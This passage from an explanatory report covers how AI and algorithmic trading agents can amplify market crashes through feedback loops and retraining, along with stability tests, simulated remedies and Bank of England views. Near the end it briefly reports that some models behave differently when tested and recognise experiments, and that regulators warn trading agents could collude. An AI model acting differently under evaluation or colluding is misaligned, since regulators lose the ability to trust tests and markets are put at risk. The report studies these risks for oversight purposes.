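The arithmetic of the loop is nevertheless familiar. Kohli considers investors who sell after losses. If an initial fall leads to sales that cause a further fall κ (kappa) times as large, and so on, then

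total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ)

A κ of 0.5 doubles the initial fall, and a κ of 0.8 makes it five times as large. The feedback slope α has the same role in the price equation.

The main difference is that κ can change within minutes. It depends on how far a given sale moves the price, which depends on how many other traders are ready to buy. Suppose κ is 0.15 on an ordinary day, so that the loop makes a price fall about 18 percent larger. If standing orders shrink to a fifth of their normal level, as they did in October 2014, and each sale then moves the price five times as far, κ rises to 0.75 and the loop makes the same fall four times as large. A market can therefore pass every test in calm conditions and be close to the threshold an hour later, even if no trader has changed their view of what any asset is worth.

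The quick recoveries are further evidence that these episodes did not involve the kind of learning that economists model. In the model of Adam and colleagues, share prices take years to return to normal after a boom because investors have to unlearn their optimism. In the five episodes, prices recovered as soon as forced sales stopped or buyers came back.

Speed alone does not rule out learning, however. If a program updates its forecast after every second's price with a gain of 0.05, the weight on its earlier forecast halves in about 14 seconds, so it could learn and forget a trend several times during the twelve-minute episode of October 2014. The published evidence neither shows that programs did this nor rules it out.

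Learning is a more plausible cause of the build-up to these episodes than of the episodes themselves. Funds increased their leverage over years of falling profits before 2007 and during months of low volatility before August 2024. In both cases, they had learned from experience to see the strategy as safe, partly in a market where few others were using it yet. After the 2007 losses, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move should practically never happen. Khandani and Lo quote an investment-bank study that blamed risk models for not allowing for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion". The models had learned from a period when fewer funds traded this way. This explanation is plausible, but the build-up also fits a simpler one, in which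 managers understood the risk and took it because their competitors did.

### Why it is so hard to blame learning

To attribute an episode to learning, an investigator would have to show that a program responded differently to the same market conditions because it had updated itself on recent data, and that prices would have moved differently without the update.

Order records alone are not enough to show that a trading program learned during an episode. An investigator also needs the program's settings or parameters at each moment, the data it received, and a log of every update. A change in behaviour can have other causes, such as a fixed rule reaching a threshold or a person stepping in. In October 2014, for example, some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traditional market makers' trading pattern changed during the 2010 crash,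 but a limit on how much they were willing to hold could explain the change without any learning.

For the second, the investigator would have to rerun the episode with the program frozen, as Shimao did with simulated investors. In a real market, this requires a model of how every other trader would have reacted.

Outsiders rarely have data on individual traders' orders. Public data on the 2010 futures market don't identify who placed each order, and US law bars the agencies that hold the names from publishing individual firms' transactions. Even the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC lacked data on trades between dealers and their customers, on interest rate swaps and on options. What happened can be disputed even when detailed records exist. Kirilenko and colleagues note that a market data company claimed the large seller of May 2010 never placed orders priced to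 trade immediately, while two researchers with access to the seller's trades found that half of its orders were.

Economists do not agree on the size of the positions involved in the August 2024 turbulence. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the yen carry trade at roughly $250 billion, which they think is more likely too low than too high. Speculators' positions in yen futures, the only part that anyone can follow closely, were about $14 billion, while the broadest measure of yen lending to offshore centres was about $500 billion. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) found that hedge funds had become more exposed to the markets at the centre of the turbulence, but its data do not cover the first days of August.

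Even insiders may not know what happened to the quantitative funds. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals already knew and that only outsiders had to guess. A year later they had changed their minds. Each firm knew its own trades, but probably none saw how its selling fitted with everybody else's.

AI agents built on language models could make this easier in one respect, because what such an agent learns while trading is in its prompt, which its owner can store. The agent's own explanations are weaker evidence, as the GPT-3.5 forecasters showed. An investigator would still need the stored prompts from many competing firms for the same few minutes. Kohli noted at the end of October 2026 that large-scale data on trading by AI agents did not yet exist.

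## How can stability be tested and improved?

Researchers can test stability in a simulated market by changing the agents' forecasts and seeing how the price responds. This lets them estimate how close the market is to instability before any agent trades real money, whereas investigators of a real crash have to work with whatever records survive.

### Measuring the feedback slope

The test starts by measuring the feedback slope α. In the asset market, a tester would run one period and record the price, then rerun it with the same random shocks but with 2 added to every forecast. The price would be 1.90 higher, which gives a slope of 1.90/2, or 0.95.

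Both runs need the same shocks because noise would otherwise hide the response. A tester who can't reuse the shocks could instead raise all forecasts by one unit in half of the periods and lower them by one unit in the other half. With the noise of the Amsterdam experiment, it would then take about 440 periods to tell a slope of 20/21 from a slope of one. Real markets never repeat their shocks, and they may change a good deal in 440 periods.

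A firm in a real market also can't shift anyone else's forecasts, so it can measure only its own influence, a slope of about 0.16 for each of the six forecasters in the asset market. Someone has to add up the slopes and also keep a separate figure for each type of trader, because the total can look safe even when groups push in opposite directions, as in the grain market.

A tester should repeat the measurement with larger shifts and fewer standing orders in the market, because a slope measured in calm conditions may not hold under stress.

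### Adding the learning rule

If agents learn with a constant gain γ, the slope must lie between 1 − 2/γ and 1 for the market to be stable. Refitting a model on only the newest data gives it a gain of one. Suppose a tester measures a slope of −3 in a crop market, with a margin of error of ±0.5. A slope of −2.5 allows gains up to 0.57, but a slope of −3.5 allows gains only up to 0.44. Agents with a gain of 0.3 therefore pass, agents with a gain of 0.7 fail, and for a gain of 0.5 the tester needs more data.

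When a market has several assets, the tester shifts the forecasts for one asset at a time and records how every price responds. The responses to each shift form one column of the matrix of slopes. The market is stable if the size of 1 − γ(1 − λ) is below one for every eigenvalue λ (lambda) of that matrix.

For example, suppose each of two prices rises by 0.5 when its own forecast rises by one. Raising the forecast of the first price by one also raises the second price by 1.2, and raising the forecast of the second by one lowers the first by 1.2. The eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.2i. Their real part is below one, so the equilibrium is E-stable, but their magnitude is 1.3, so full retraining makes errors grow by 30 percent each round. Agents with a gain below about 0.59 would still converge.

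### How many simulated runs are enough?

Nobody sets a gain for a language model, and a formula for small disturbances can't show what happens after a large one, so the tester also has to simulate the intended mix of agents many times. A single run is weak evidence because the market with six different language models had a bubble in about half of its runs, although only the random seed changed.

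If bubbles occur in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest bubble rate consistent with n calm runs at 95 percent confidence.

| Runs, all without a bubble | Bubble rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fifty runs without a bubble are consistent with a bubble rate of up to about 6 percent. At that rate, if each run covers 50 trading days, the chance of a bubble in a year is roughly one in four. Saxena and colleagues ran only six markets for some of the models that never produced a bubble, so by the same calculation those models' true rate could be as high as 39 percent. For the models whose prices hardly moved from 60, the prices themselves are better evidence of stability than the number of runs without a bubble.

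Simulation runs without a crash are evidence only about the conditions simulated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language-model traders react to a news headline. In one setting, the market crashed in 4 percent of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. Ten runs with 200 agents would have had about a two-in-three chance of showing no crash.

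Running many simulations need not be expensive. The researchers measured how each model reacts, then had simulated agents follow the measured pattern. As a check, they asked one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for each agent's decision during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, as it did with the measured pattern.

### A stability margin for bond dealers

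*REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) presents a test for dealers who use machine learning to set their corporate bond quotes. The half-spread is the difference between a bond's estimated value and the dealer's buying or selling price. A narrow spread attracts ordinary clients, but also informed ones, who trade just before the price moves against the dealer.

Each time the dealer retrains its model, the model treats the amount of informed trading at the last spread as fixed. A narrow spread attracts a lot of informed trading, so the retrained model sets a wide one. Informed clients then trade less, and the next retraining narrows the spread again. The spread swings back and forth, as crop prices do when farmers decide how much to plant from last year's price.

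The retraining modulus is the factor by which each refit multiplies an error in the spread. Nagarajan and Ashok calculate it as

modulus = how fast informed trading grows as the spread narrows ÷ how sharply the dealer's objective curves around its best spread

The dealer's objective is roughly its expected profit, and the curvature of this objective depends on how quickly clients stop trading as the spread widens. A desk can estimate these quantities from its own records of quotes and trades before it deploys a model. Retraining converges near the stable spread if the modulus is below one.

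At a modulus of 1.21, a one-cent error would grow to nearly seven cents after ten refits. In a simulated market with this modulus, ordinary retraining drove the half-spread down to 0.16. A corrected method estimated how informed trading responds to the spread, accounted for that response, and settled at a half-spread of 3.19. A neural network that had to learn the response without a formula did not settle.

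Nagarajan and Ashok checked their formula by making simulated informed clients react more and more strongly. When the market was well inside the stable range, the formula was accurate, with a predicted modulus of 0.43 and a measured one of 0.39. But it predicted that the market would become unstable at a reaction strength of 4.70, and the simulated market did so at about 3.17. A desk that relied on the formula would therefore have approved an unstable market with a reaction strength of 4. The dealer's own trading had raised the market's liquidity to 2.3 times the level the formula assumed. With the actual liquidity, the formula put the threshold between 2.8 and 3.0.

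The test also accounts for small samples by classifying a market as stable or unstable only if the whole margin of error lies on one side of the threshold. Otherwise, it returns "undecided".

Competition makes the problem worse. One simulated dealer had a modulus of 0.79, which is stable. Two dealers who shared the same informed clients had a joint modulus of 1.37, and three had 2.48. Each dealer could have passed a test on its own while the market as a whole failed. These three figures come from a single random seed. The number of bonds mattered less, since the modulus stayed near 0.5 from 8 to 128 bonds.

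Every instability in the study occurred in a simulator. Nagarajan and Ashok inferred typical spreads from 36 years of publicly available market data, such as the VIX. They had no records of dealers' trades and set the behaviour of informed clients from published ratios. From these data they calculated headroom, the strongest reaction by informed clients that retraining could withstand. Headroom fell between calm periods and crises by a factor of 4.4 for bonds of companies with good credit ratings and 4.3 for riskier bonds.

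Retraining would not necessarily have been unstable in a crisis, because dealers widen their spreads in bad times and informed clients then react less. At the spreads in the data, the modulus for the safer bonds fell from 0.85 in calm markets to 0.14 in crises, so the market was closest to the threshold when it was calm. The crisis estimate is the least reliable, because it is based on 74 days of data that the formula fitted badly.

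### Smaller and staggered updates

Retraining less often gives people more time to notice the swings in an unstable market, but it does not make the market stable. If each refit multiplies the error by −1.21, the error changes sign and grows by 21% each time, whether the owner refits every week or every year.

Smaller updates help when the slope is steep and negative. Nagarajan and Ashok let a dealer's model take only a few steps towards the new best fit at each retraining. In a simulated market with a modulus of about 1.2, errors shrank with five steps and grew with eight. Their formula, which is equivalent to the constant-gain condition, put the limit at 5.75 steps. Five steps cover about 87 percent of the distance to the new best fit, within the 91 percent that the condition allows.

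Staggering refits can also help, since firms that take turns may converge when firms that refit simultaneously would not. But the schedule must not slow down traders whose reactions steady the market, as the farmers' reactions did in the grain market.

Lower gains would calm a market with a slope just below one, but no trader has a reason to lower its gain alone, so the change would require a common rule.

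If the total slope is above one, no change to the learning schedule can stabilize the market, and agents have to act less strongly on their forecasts. Position limits make them do so only once they reach those limits. Closer to the equilibrium, the slope is unchanged, so beliefs still move away from it until agents reach their limits.

Limits that tie a fund's holdings to its capital can also force sales. A fund with 100 of its own money and 300 of borrowed money owns shares worth 400. After a 5 percent fall, the shares are worth 380 and the fund's own capital is 80. If it may hold shares worth at most four times its capital, it has to sell 60, or 16 percent of its shares. If the limit were twice its capital and the fund started at that limit, the same fall would force it to sell only 5 percent.

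### Varying the models or varying the automation

Kohli tested several remedies in a simulated market where AI agents manage 5 percent of all shares for their clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US companies, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. Half of the agents use volatility targets, and 30 percent halve a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15 percent. Kohli drew the underlying returns from real returns between 1990 and 2022.

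The main measure is how far the agents push the market down over five days, taken at the level that only 1 percent of five-day periods exceed. In the basic version, this was about 1.4 percent, 1.8 times as large as with conventional automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each portfolio once a month. The table shows how much each remedy changed this measure, with 95 percent margins of error.

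| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Spread clients equally across ten AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Make each client's advice much more personal | +6% (±3) |
| Add a lot of random noise to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap the agents' total trading when it surges | −35% (±4) |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

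Varying the agents' views did not help because views mostly move money from one share to another. A market-wide fall requires many agents to cut their holdings at once, which the risk rules make them do. Combining the three remedies that worked had no measurable cost to clients.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. Varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65 percent when every agent used a volatility target, but by only 8 percent, within the margin of error, when every agent cut its holdings after losses. Slower trading worked better in the second case, reducing the worst falls by 34 percent.

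Having more providers limited the damage when one failed. When a provider serving 80 percent of clients gave its agents false bad news, the market fell by up to 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when the provider was one of ten equal ones.

Part of Kohli's result follows from the design of the agents. Each client has a fixed target for how much to hold in shares, and the agent's views only tilt the portfolio around it. In the laboratory markets, where forecasts set the price of the only share, changing the model could change the outcome from a bubble in every run to no bubbles at all. Varied models may therefore matter more when agents also decide how much to invest overall. Kohli's agents are rule-based rather than language models, and other investors appear only as a formula for how far trades move prices.

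Slower trading also has limits. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, splitting sales into smaller pieces raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but 400 or more agents still crashed the market in every run. Deeper markets also take more agents to crash, but 1,500 agents would be only about 1 percent of Robinhood's accounts for trading agents.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall of 39.7 percent by 8.6 percentage points. With the three remedies, they deepened it by 2.5 points, although this figure is very uncertain. The 2008 crash did not become deeper, because the agents sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

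Kohli's index could let a regulator monitor this risk without seeing any client's trades. It combines how much the agents' total trading varies, how volatile the market is, and how far trades move the price. Across simulated economies, the index explained 56 percent of the variation in later falls, while the agents' market share explained 23 percent and the concentration of AI providers explained none. Firms would only have to submit totals, and they could add random noise to protect their clients' privacy.

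### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large price move, and a kill switch shuts an agent down. Both can stop a loop of forced selling, as the pause in May 2010 probably did. But neither changes the agents' forecasts, so if every agent in the asset market forecasts 70 before a pause, they will all still forecast 70 after it. A kill switch may also remove agents that had standing orders in the market, which would make the remaining trades move the price further.

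Regulators also have to decide what should trigger these measures. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) describes a pilot study in which rational agents produced the most volatile returns but not the most persistent stress. It concludes that volatility alone is a poor trigger and that rules should target particular behaviour rather than impose uniform limits. For example, exchanges could charge higher fees to traders who cancel a large share of their orders.

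### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 1 April 2026 Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on herding.

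In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. She said the Bank was working with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank on simulations to find which design features cause agents to herd. The simulations can also test possible remedies, including market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and agents whose objectives include public policy goals. Breeden did not commit the Bank to any of these remedies, but she said that existing rules were not written for autonomous agents and that it was probably unrealistic for a person to oversee everything an agent does. Seers (2026) described her comments as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

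Hall gave a stronger warning, reported on 12 November in Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on 26 November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee judged that the most important financial institutions and services still made little use of autonomous agents, but wanted safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. The committee noted that problems could arise even if every agent works as its owner intended, as the bond-dealer simulations also imply.

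Business Quarter also gives figures from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. They cover matters such as testing, management oversight and incident handling, which mostly concern individual firms.

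### Objections

Some evidence suggests that regulators worry too much about herding. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and copy others, affected at most 9 percent of the models' decisions, compared with about 20 percent of the professionals'.

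That finding is not conclusive. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) discusses it alongside another study, in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. Agents can also make the same trade without watching each other, because they share training data, risk rules or mistakes. An experiment on copying does not test for this, though it is how Kohli's agents cause market-wide falls.

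Another objection is that risk rules exist to protect clients, and regulators would be asking firms to change them to benefit the market. Kohli replies that every client would still have a risk limit if the settings varied. But some clients would get settings their firm would not otherwise have chosen, and the finding that this costs them nothing comes from a simulation.

Tests may also mislead. Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, and five of the 15 models in Saxena and colleagues' market showed signs of recognising the experiment. Changing the numbers and wording makes models less likely to recognise a test but can't rule it out. A regulator would therefore have to compare the simulations with records of live trading across firms. No study reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* has collected such records.
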